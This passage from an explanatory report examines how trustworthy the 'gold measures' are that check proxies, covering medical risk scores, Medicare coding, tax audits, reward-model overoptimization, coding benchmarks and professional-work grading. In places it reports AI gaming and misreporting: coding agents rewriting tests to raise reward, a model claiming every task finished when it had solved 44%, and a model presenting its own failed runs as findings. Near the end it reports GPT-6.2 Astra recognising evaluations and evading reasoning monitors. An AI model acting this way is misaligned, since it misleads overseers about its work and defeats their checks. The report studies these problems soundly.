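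Medicare has partly fixed the measure. A new version of the risk model, phased in from 2024 to 2026, removes or limits the diagnoses that private plans recorded most aggressively. MedPAC estimates that the new version lowered coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years.

A uniform discount works less well because coding intensity varies so much between plans. In 2024, eight organizations had coding intensity above 20%, while 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the government's discount, so the discount penalized those plans. Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation, cites a MedPAC finding that about half of coding intensity comes from health risk assessments and from chart reviews, in which plans search old records for more diagnoses. Medicare proposed new limits on chart reviews for 2027, but Brookings (2026) warns that insurers may find other ways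 to report many of the same diagnoses.

The illness count in the hospital audit also relied on diagnosis codes, and the patients were in contracts that made the hospital partly responsible for their costs. MedPAC notes that some contracts of this kind in traditional Medicare also encourage more coding, though less strongly than Medicare Advantage does. The hospital may therefore already have had some incentive to record more diagnoses, which would raise the count.

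But no one got a place in the care program because of the count. The audit also compared Black and White patients at the same hospital, so extra coding that affected both groups equally couldn't have created the gap between them. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed a gap in the same direction as the diagnoses did.

If the hospital began choosing patients by recorded illness, its staff would have a reason to record more of it, though a weaker one than in Medicare Advantage, where each additional common condition is worth about $3,400 a year. Regular comparisons with laboratory results would show whether the number of recorded conditions was becoming a less accurate measure of patients' health.

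Optimizing a gold reward can also make it unreliable. Gao and colleagues could trust theirs during the experiment because they tracked it without optimizing for it. A developer who trained a chatbot on it directly would need another measure to tell whether the answers were getting better.

### Losses that an average conceals

Overoptimization studies have a limitation too, because they plot the average gold reward over many prompts, which can hide a drop on some of them. Similarly, no one could tell from the total number of chronic conditions found that Black patients had lost nearly half their places because the hospital used cost as its label.

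An average can also mislead a developer about when to stop optimizing. Suppose the gold reward under best-of-n follows the curve R = d(a − b d) for each of two groups of users, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Both groups have a = 1, but b is 0.2 for a majority of 90% and 0.8 for a minority of 10%, perhaps because the reward model saw few of the minority's prompts in training. The average gold reward peaks at 0.96 when d is 1.92, or about 110 answers per prompt. At that point, the majority has gained 1.18 and the minority has lost 1.04. The minority's own gold reward peaks at about three answers per prompt.

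Sahoo and Shenk break their results down by legal task, not by user. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, but by very different amounts. It dropped from 85% to 10% on one task about federal court jurisdiction and from 60% to 35% on questions about consumer contracts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the individual figures are rough.

A breakdown by user would require records of who wrote each prompt, just as the hospital audit required records of race. Researchers could then draw a separate gold reward curve for each group. A single gold reward model gives an answer the same rating whoever reads it, so the curves could show that one group's prompts get worse answers, but not that the groups disagree about what a good answer is. To find that out, researchers would need separate ratings from people in each group.

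## How far can the gold measures in use be trusted?

A gold measure doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be better than the score it tests. The hospital audit, the chatbot experiments and Medicare's coding problem suggest five tests of whether it is:

1. Its errors are independent of the proxy's errors. Averaging reward models with similar training does not reveal the mistakes they have in common.
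2. It is close to the ideal target. An illness count is a good guide to a patient's need but a poor guide to whether extra appointments would help.
3. Researchers can afford it for enough cases. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a model because of the cost.
4. The people or instruments that produce it can judge correctly. Evaluators who had three minutes for each question often approved wrong answers.
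5. The system under test does not influence it. Private Medicare plans record more diagnoses because their payments depend on them.

No gold measure in common use fully passes all five tests. A flawed measure can still support a conclusion if researchers know the direction of its errors.

### Missed diagnoses

The illness count in the hospital audit partly fails the test of independence. A patient who can't get to a clinic has low bills and also few recorded diagnoses, so the training label and the gold measure miss some of the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend further measures in their playbook, such as laboratory results. These don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis or a billing code, but they do require a visit, so they also miss people who never come.

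The playbook also lists recorded diagnoses among its examples of risky training labels. Whether an illness gets a billing code depends partly on the doctor, the hospital's billing practices and the patient's insurance.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) compares doctors' diagnoses of diabetes with a better measure. The researchers used data on 18,000 adults from a US health survey that tested participants' blood for diabetes and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with it. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, race and ethnicity. They then checked its predictions against a fuller label, which counted people as diabetic if either a doctor or the blood test had found the disease.

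The predicted risks were too low for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Giving the model race as an input didn't prevent this, because the fault was in the label. The error matters because people generally benefit from screening once their risk passes about 1.5%, and an underestimate can put a patient's predicted risk below that threshold when their true risk is above it.

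Figures on Alzheimer's disease give a better idea of how large the problem can be. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare claims identify only 50% to 65% of the cases that in-person assessments find. It also compares diagnoses in the records of older patients at UCLA Health, a Los Angeles hospital system, with estimates of how common the disease is among people over 65. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

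| Group | Estimated prevalence | Diagnosed at UCLA | Diagnosed as a share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.0% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Black | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 14.0% | 4.3% | 31% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% |

Alzheimer's is equally common in White and Hispanic patients according to the diagnoses, but 40% more common in Hispanic people according to the population estimates. The last column is rough because the estimates come from other populations, including a long-running study in Chicago, and UCLA's patients may be healthier than those populations.

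If diagnoses are this incomplete, the hospital audit probably understated the disparity. For example, if doctors had recorded all of the White patients' conditions but only 90% of the Black patients', the true gap at the cutoff for automatic identification would be 40%, rather than the 26% the audit found.

Undercounting Black patients' illnesses does more harm if a hospital retrains its model on the illness count than if it only uses the count to audit the model. The undercount makes an audit too lenient, but the cost model failed anyway. A model retrained on the count learns to reproduce the error, so its scores will rank some sick patients too low.

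### Errors made by the assessor

A faulty gold measure can also create a disparity that doesn't exist. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, recorded conversations with 112 high school and college students in India, from both cities and rural areas, who all spoke English as a second language. They ran the recordings through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and compared the output with transcripts by freelance transcribers. The usual measure is the word error rate:

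word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the human transcript.

With the original transcripts as the gold measure, all three systems appeared to do much worse on rural speakers than on urban ones. Mishra and Gorana's team then corrected the transcripts in two rounds, first undoing the transcribers' grammar fixes and then adding filler and unfinished words. The gap between rural and urban speakers disappeared, and the error rates fell to around 0.1, an industry benchmark.

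The transcribers, who lived in cities, had corrected the students' grammar even though they had been told not to, and they found more to correct in the rural students' speech. In an invented example, a student says "he go to market yesterday" and the system transcribes it exactly. If the transcriber writes "he went to the market yesterday", the system is scored as making one substitution and one deletion in six words, an error rate of 33% for a perfect transcript.

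The audit was small, and the team that corrected the transcripts also ran the comparison. But the explanation is specific enough for anyone to check by listening to the recordings. That is a great advantage over an illness count, because there is no comparable record of conditions that doctors never diagnosed.

Chest X-ray labels have a similar problem. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained models to recognize X-rays that show no disease and found that the models did much worse on older patients. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had marked "No Finding", only 64.1% of the labels were right. Label accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients aged 80 and over and highest for those aged 18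 to 40.

So the models may look worse on older patients partly because the labels for those patients are less accurate. Older patients may also have more illnesses at once, which would make the task harder for the models, the software and the radiologist. The radiologist read only the reports, not the X-rays, and so could catch the software's mistakes but not those of the doctors who wrote the reports.

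Zhang and colleagues then followed the playbook's advice and tried two other measures, death in the hospital and length of stay. Patients of different ages with the same score had quite different lengths of stay. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from faulty labels or from hospitals reasonably keeping older patients longer, and adding measures is less useful when the reason they disagree is unknown.

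### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has one of the best gold measures of any agency that ranks people by risk. Most of its audits are of returns it selected as suspicious, so the results don't measure errors in the returns it passed over. But each year it also audits a random sample, almost line by line, to estimate how accurately people report their taxes. Because the sample is random, the selection system doesn't affect who is in it.

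Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used 71,878 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014, to study why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low and middle incomes. Even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS was more likely to audit those who were Black.

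One possible explanation was what the audits targeted. According to public documents, the main program for auditing these claimants looks for people who claim too much in credits, but people can also underpay by hiding income. The random audits measured both, so the researchers could simulate the IRS ranking claimants by one or the other. Each rule in the table audits 1.45% of claimants, the actual rate in 2014.

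| Rule for selecting returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the disparity. The largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns more often contain a mistake about which children they may claim. (The rules for claiming a child are complicated for unmarried parents, which may be part of the reason.)

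The two rules based on true amounts can't be used in practice, since nobody knows the amounts before an audit. But they serve as a check, showing that the reversal comes from the choice of target (label choice, in the hospital audit's terms) and not from poor predictions.

Targeting all underreported tax would also find more of it, an average of $10,164 per audited return compared with $5,952. It would cost more because an audit of substantial business income costs about $370, while other audits of these claimants cost about $23. The extra cost is small compared with the extra tax found, but the IRS doesn't collect all the tax it detects and has a limited number of examiners who can do the harder audits.

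The random audits are nearly free of selection, but they can't show which target the IRS ought to measure. The federal government has designated these credits as programs at high risk of improper payments, which gives the IRS a reason to pursue overclaims in particular.

Random audits also miss some hidden income. Their known inaccuracies are mostly among people with the highest incomes, so Elzayn and colleagues expect little effect on results for credit claimants. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses random audits to show that underreporting becomes more common as income rises and that the average correction is largest in the top tenth. Yet in recent years the IRS had audited the lowest earners as often as the highest. If random audits miss the most hidden income at the top, the mismatch between underreporting and audit rates is even larger than these results suggest.

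The main obstacle is cost. Random audits were only about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns, and the researchers had to combine five years of them to get precise results.

### Pain reports and X-ray grades

In medicine, the natural gold measure is often an expert's reading of a test. The ethics paper *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses a study by Pierson and colleagues as its case study, in which patients' reports overturned such a reading.

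Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a five-level scale, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. If the grade is the gold measure, the extra pain must come from outside the knee, perhaps from stress or isolation, and a doctor might offer painkillers or counseling instead of surgery.

Pierson and colleagues instead used the patient's pain score as the label. They trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 people to predict the pain reported in each knee, then tested it on 1,295 other people. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among those with the same network score. The radiologists' grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and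 the network's score for 43%.

The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of pain that shows in the knee. That makes the result persuasive, because a pain report alone can't show whether the cause is in the joint. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, which suggests it wasn't just recognizing race from the image and predicting pain from that. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's advantage over the grade in explaining the gap fell by about half.

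Pain reports have weaknesses too. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. If surgeons relied on pain scores alone, patients who wanted an operation would have a reason to report more pain.

The choice between the two measures could affect who qualifies for surgery. Pierson and colleagues estimated that replacing the grade with the network's score, while keeping the total number of severe cases the same, would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%. They couldn't test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

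The choice of gold measure is also partly a value judgment. A hospital choosing between the grade and pain is deciding whether surgery is for damaged joints or for people who hurt. Data can show that the two measures pick out different people and that the grade misses something physical, but not how much weight a surgeon should give to relieving pain when the scan looks mild.

### Gold reward models

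A gold reward model does well on two of the tests, because it is cheap and the chatbot under test doesn't train against it. It does worse on independence and closeness to the ideal target. Developers train it on human preferences, so it can inherit its raters' mistakes. It is also the same kind of system as the proxy, often with similar training data.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) are unusually frank about the limits of their gold model, which they call a "learned anchor" and say is not an established measure of human writing quality. They studied models that judge short stories. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with the story that had more votes labelled as the better one. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. One of the smaller proxies, with 4 billion parameters,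 agreed with the gold model 83.2% of the time. The proxy was therefore closer to the gold model than the gold model was to the votes, which are themselves a loose measure of good writing.

Their main result may depend on this choice. Some proxies gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. On stories written by people, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only proxies did. But when the researchers trained chatbots against the proxies, the verdict-only proxies led to stories that the gold model rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

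The researchers used a verdict-only gold model from the same family as the proxies and trained it by the same method as the verdict-only proxies. Those proxies might therefore share more of its quirks than the others do, and chatbots trained with them would then score higher without writing better stories. The researchers' limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Shared errors like these inflate the apparent gain from optimization. Suppose that the gold reward is true quality plus an error, and that the proxy reward contains the same error plus another of its own. All three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. For an answer with proxy reward p,

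expected gold reward = p × 1.5 / 2 = 0.75p

expected true quality = p × 1 / 2 = 0.50p

A third of the gain in the gold reward is not real, and an experiment that records only the two rewards can't detect this.

Proxies and gold models can be very similar. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three proxies on 5,000 pairs of answers. One public reward model agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of the pairs, or 85.7% after further training on the gold model's labels. A larger public model agreed on 95.2% without that training. With agreement that high, the gold model can reveal few of the proxy's mistakes, unless the two disagree more often as optimization changes the answers.

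Using more than one gold model would show how much a result depends on the choice of model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses two, the reward model Skywork-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, but pairs each with different language models. Having both rate the same answers would be more informative.

### When people were the gold measure

Overoptimization appeared in human judgments before anyone used a gold reward model to study it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against one reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how far each moved from its starting point. When people compared the summaries, light optimization had improved them but heavier optimization had made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. With enough optimization, the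 reward model's ratings became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

This experiment is the best evidence that the fall in gold reward isn't peculiar to using one model to imitate another. But the evidence is coarse, because the experiment covered only a handful of optimization levels and used an early version of the reward model. A few human measurements are enough to show a rise and a fall, but not to determine which formula describes the curve.

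In one of the study's comparisons, two human labelers agreed only 66.9% of the time, and the largest reward model nearly matched that figure. A reward model can therefore seem about as good as a person at judging ordinary summaries and still become worse than useless after enough optimization.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) returned to human ratings with a more precise method in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the others' ratings as the gold measure. In another test, GPT-4o supplied the proxy. To imitate optimization, they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed.

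They prove that for very light optimization the gain is approximately

gain ≈ A × d + B × d²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. A equals √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human rating, times the standard deviation of the human rating. With a perfect correlation, the first term is the theoretical limit σ√(2 × KL), and with a correlation of 0.5 it is half of that. B describes how the curve starts to bend. If B is negative, the gain is beginning to level off.

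This has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues chose for its fit to their data. The theorem gives a reason to expect that form near the starting point, whatever the gold measure is.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and predicted the curve for the rest. Predictions using both terms were more accurate than those using A alone or those based only on how consistent the ratings were. A developer could therefore forecast the curve from a few hundred rated items before starting to optimize.

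The forecasts cover KL divergences only up to 0.10 nats. Choosing the better of two answers already reaches 0.19 nats, so the tests stop well short of the region where overoptimization appears. The method also needs items that people have already rated, but a chatbot in training keeps producing new, unrated ones. When the researchers trained a real language model, they scored its answers with a "silver" reward model. By that measure, the gain was about half the ideal at the same KL divergence.

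Human judgments are closer to the ideal target than a model's are, but they are also an imperfect gold measure, because a chatbot trained to win people's approval can get better at convincing them of wrong answers.

### Must a synthetic gold measure be right?

A good defense of gold reward models is that they don't need to be right. Studies of overoptimization measure how the score on a target changes when a developer optimizes an imperfect copy of it, so the target can be almost anything, as long as it stays fixed and researchers can measure it at every point. A gold model that wrongly scores "pothole" above "sponge" as the answer to a riddle is still a fixed target that a proxy can approximate poorly.

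*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a small model imitating a large gold model stands in for a large reward model imitating the far more complex judgment of people. Wolf and colleagues likewise justify their 7-billion-parameter gold model on the grounds that it is much larger than their proxies. The gold model's size makes it harder for the proxy to copy it exactly, which the experiment needs, but doesn't bring the gold model any closer to what people want.

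The defense works well for questions about the general shape of the curve. A rise followed by a fall has appeared with gold models of several sizes and with people as the gold measure, so it doesn't seem to depend on any one gold measure.

The defense that a gold model need not be right works less well for questions about amounts, such as how far a developer can safely optimize. The answer depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the target, and a reward model may make quite different errors when it imitates another model than when it imitates people. A neural network may be much easier to copy than a person, in which case the experiments would put the peak too late. The defense is weakest when researchers use a gold model to decide which of two methods produces better answers, as in the comparison of story judges, because the gold model then has to be right at least about the difference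 between the two.

Researchers could test the amounts directly by having people compare answers from several points on a gold reward curve. Neither Raychev and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues did this for heavily optimized answers. Measuring five points, each with a standard error of two percentage points, would take about 3,100 judgments, which would not be very expensive. That would be too little data to fit a formula, but enough to see whether people's preferences start to fall at roughly the same place as the gold reward.

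## For which tasks does advanced AI have a trustworthy gold measure?

Most of the work that people give to AI is harder to check than a formal mathematical proof, which a computer can verify at almost no cost, but easier to check than a model's intentions, which no instrument can read. The table ranks five kinds of task by how well the best available gold measure does on the five tests (independence, closeness to the ideal target, cost, competence and freedom from influence).

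| Kind of task | Best gold measure available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | The formal statement may not say what people meant |
| Software | Review by the people who maintain the code | Reviews are expensive, and reviewers often disagree |
| Professional work | Hand grading against the standard for paid work | Grading is slow, and graders can miss hidden faults |
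| Advice and research judgment | What happens later | Results come late and don't show what would have happened otherwise |
| Work beyond the assessor's competence, honesty, intentions | None | The assessor can't tell, or the model may recognize the test |

A task's difficulty has little to do with how trustworthy its gold measure is. AI has proved theorems that physicists and mathematicians had wanted proved for decades, and in one respect those proofs are easier to grade than a chart for a research report.

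### Formal proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step against the rules of logic. Checking the proof requires no knowledge of physics, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. Any errors in the program are unrelated to the model's errors, and the program takes little compute to run.

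Checking a formal proof tests the reasoning, so it is a much stronger check than comparing a final answer with a known one, which is how developers often train models on mathematics. Wang and colleagues point out that when only the final answer is checked, a model can guess it, or make up the reasoning behind it, and still get full marks.

The checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Five outside experts reviewed the Yang–Mills result. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later that month, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can determine whether the proof is valid and that the hard question is whether it proves what OpenAI announced.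 At first, the formal statement that OpenAI put forward for checking its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A small invented example shows how a valid proof can be worthless. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal statement is that for every whole number N there is a p such that

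p > N, and p and p + 2 are both prime

But suppose the author writes this instead:

if p > N, then p and p + 2 are both prime

The new statement is trivial. Choosing p = 0 makes "p > N" false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof, and the theorem would establish nothing about primes.

The expert who reads a formal statement does the same job as the hospital auditor who asks what a risk score actually predicts. The work takes time and skill, but people need to do it only once per statement. After they agree on the wording, a computer can check any number of attempted proofs. A developer who supplies both the theorem and the proof has partly chosen its own gold measure, so it is safer for someone else to write the theorem, preferably before the proof exists.

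Famous problems attract experts who will read the statements closely for free, but a company that uses AI to prove thousands of small facts about its own software may have nobody who does. Validity is also only one of the things people want from mathematics. Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on, which no proof checker could have detected.

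### Software

Programmers want code that solves the problem and that other people can maintain. Running tests is an easy, automatic check, but passing them is only a proxy for that goal. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the gap between passing tests and meeting the goal. The study is in effect a relabeling audit of a benchmark.

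SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR took patches for 95 of the issues, written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. It then asked four active maintainers, who decide which changes the projects accept, whether they would merge each patch into the main version of the code.

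The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the reviewers where any patch came from.

On average, the models' patches passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but maintainers would have merged a patch on only about 21%. Part of this gap comes from reviewers being strict or inconsistent, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the average gap between test results and merge decisions was 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, and maintainers still would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

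The correction matters a lot, but METR's standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in it. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. The gap would disappear only if the rate were below 40%, so the finding that tests are too lenient seems solid, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

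Some rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original issue even though it had passed the tests for it.

The comparison between models resembles the hospital audit's comparison between groups of patients. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so their test results were nearly equal. But METR found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the two Claude models' code.

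METR cautions that the result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. The reviewers also worked without the automated checks they normally have, and may have recognized some of the human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. All five models are now old, and the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

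An earlier METR comparison used 18 tasks, a single model and METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were much harder than those in the 2026 study. Human solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in 2026. Their results are therefore not directly comparable. METR also found, in a separate 2025 study of AI tools from early that year, that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. METR says the gap between tests and reviews makes that slowdown slightly less surprising.

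Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test can reject a different solution that works just as well. To look for this error, METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. But the issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for such tests, so the error is probably more common in unscreened benchmarks.

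Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of ability: the benchmark must match the work people want done, the model must not have seen the solution before, and the tests must reject incorrect code. METR's study mainly concerns the last condition. A model's own report that it has finished is an even weaker measure. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but had solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an outside check.

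The gap may widen when developers use tests as a training reward, because training can then reward the model for exploiting weaknesses in the tests. Wang and colleagues note that a coding agent can raise its reward without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests. Maintainers' decisions would be a better reward, but collecting just 296 of them required paying experts, and training needs far more. A developer could train a reward model to imitate the maintainers, but this would reintroduce learning error and include any mistakes the maintainers share.

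METR notes that maintainers' standards may also change as AI agents write and review more code, so a merge decision in 2028 may not mean the same thing as one in 2026.

### Professional work

Much professional work has no equivalent of a test suite, so researchers have people grade it by hand. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task with no help.

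In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored models' work against a list of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. According to the paper, a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a report by Hong (2026), covers a second round in November, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two models roughly tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Again, models with similar benchmark scores differed on the gold measure. With a set of tasks as small as October's, though, large differences on two or three tasks could produce most of a 17-point gap.

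None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. This is compatible with an average of 82%, because work usually has to meet all of its requirements to be usable. If every task had ten requirements, each equally hard and met independently of the others, a model that met 65% of requirements would complete about 1% of tasks in full, and one that met 82% would complete about 14%. Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be earning their points on the easy ones. Still, the example shows why an average over requirements can make a model seem closer to replacing a worker than it is.

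Epoch's average also understates progress in one way. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If graders drop each task once a model can do it, only the tasks that models fail will remain.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) has a stricter scoring rule and covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and human graders judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. Comparing each result with the professional's work should make the graders' judgments more consistent than rating it out of ten would.

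When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale AI, a data company, reported that the successes were mostly sound effects, logos and similar creative work, plus some writing and data projects, and that agents failed at complex editing and precise, multi-step instructions. It concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation, but that conclusion was soon outdated. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

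Hand grading is close to the ideal target because the people who pay for professional work judge it in much the same way. Its main problem is cost, since a grader may need hours to check a long report properly and new models come out every few months. Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work, so using them as graders would be a poor way to save money.

A grader can also see only what is in the finished work. Few flaws in a logo are hidden, but a financial model can look professional and still have a wrong formula in one cell. As AI models learn to avoid the obvious mistakes, those that remain will tend to be the ones that take longest to find, so reliable grading is likely to take longer.

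### Advice and research judgment

A competent person can judge a patch or a logo soon after it arrives, but the result that matters for advice may be years away. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers can say at once whether the answer was helpful. That rating measures approval, though, and people often approve of answers that agree with them.

Waiting for the outcome is better but not enough, because a person who took the advice and is now happy might have been happier staying where they were. The hospital's care program raised the same problem.

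Developers could get around this with a randomized trial in which some users get advice from an older model and the rest from a newer one. Suppose that half of the users who follow the older model's advice are satisfied with their careers a year later, and that the newer model raises this to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 9,800 users in each group. A large company has that many users, but by the end of the year it will have replaced both models. The trial would also measure only the average effect, not whether a particular piece of advice was good.

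Research judgment is also hard to measure because nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out. Court records have the same gap, since they don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. If a model recommends three projects out of twenty and a laboratory pursues only those three, their results show little about whether the model chose well. Experts could rate all twenty proposals in advance, but they often disagree about which research is promising. Their average rating measures how popular an idea is among them, and an original idea might score badly.

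Even a small piece of research can take a lot of checking. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake is easy to understand once someone points it out, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect it.

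Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments. In the November round, models also tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These human judgments about short projects are useful evidence, but they can't show whether a model would make good decisions about a research program over several years.

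Forecasters trying to predict when AI will automate AI research have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* argues that the trends they extrapolate rely heavily on what is easy to measure, although they care about how close AI is to doing the research itself.

A late outcome is still a gold measure if the evaluator can wait for it. A forecast that answers a precise question by a set date can be clearly checked on that date, and a forecaster who answers hundreds of such questions builds up a track record. This method doesn't work for advice such as "study law" or "fund this laboratory", because no specified event would prove it wrong.

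### Work that nobody can check

Some work is too difficult for anyone available to assess. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, students approved many programs that later failed the full set of tests, and the researchers could identify these mistakes only because they had those tests. If a model designs something that no expert understands and no test covers, people may still approve or reject it, but there is no gold measure to check their judgments against.

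Some hard tasks have a trustworthy gold measure. For example, a proof checker can confirm a proof that no human has followed. Tasks lack such a measure when their answers are hard both to produce and to check. A plan for reorganizing a national health service might be an example. Experts could find errors in parts of it, but they might disagree about the whole, and nobody could try it twice.

Another difficulty in measuring a model's honesty is that there is no agreed record of what the model had represented as true. It is often easy to establish that a statement is false, but deciding whether it is a lie requires that record. Intentions are even harder to measure, because a test can show what a model did in a given situation, but people want to know what it would do in situations that nobody has set up, including ones where it could do serious damage.

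Tests of behavior are less informative if a model can recognize them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the general risk as a model treating its evaluator as something separate from the task. Such a model can learn to satisfy the evaluator without doing what the evaluator is supposed to measure.

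A little arithmetic shows why this is worse than ordinary noise. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, recognizes a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. If it otherwise treats tests like real situations, the measured rate of misbehavior is

m × (1 − r)

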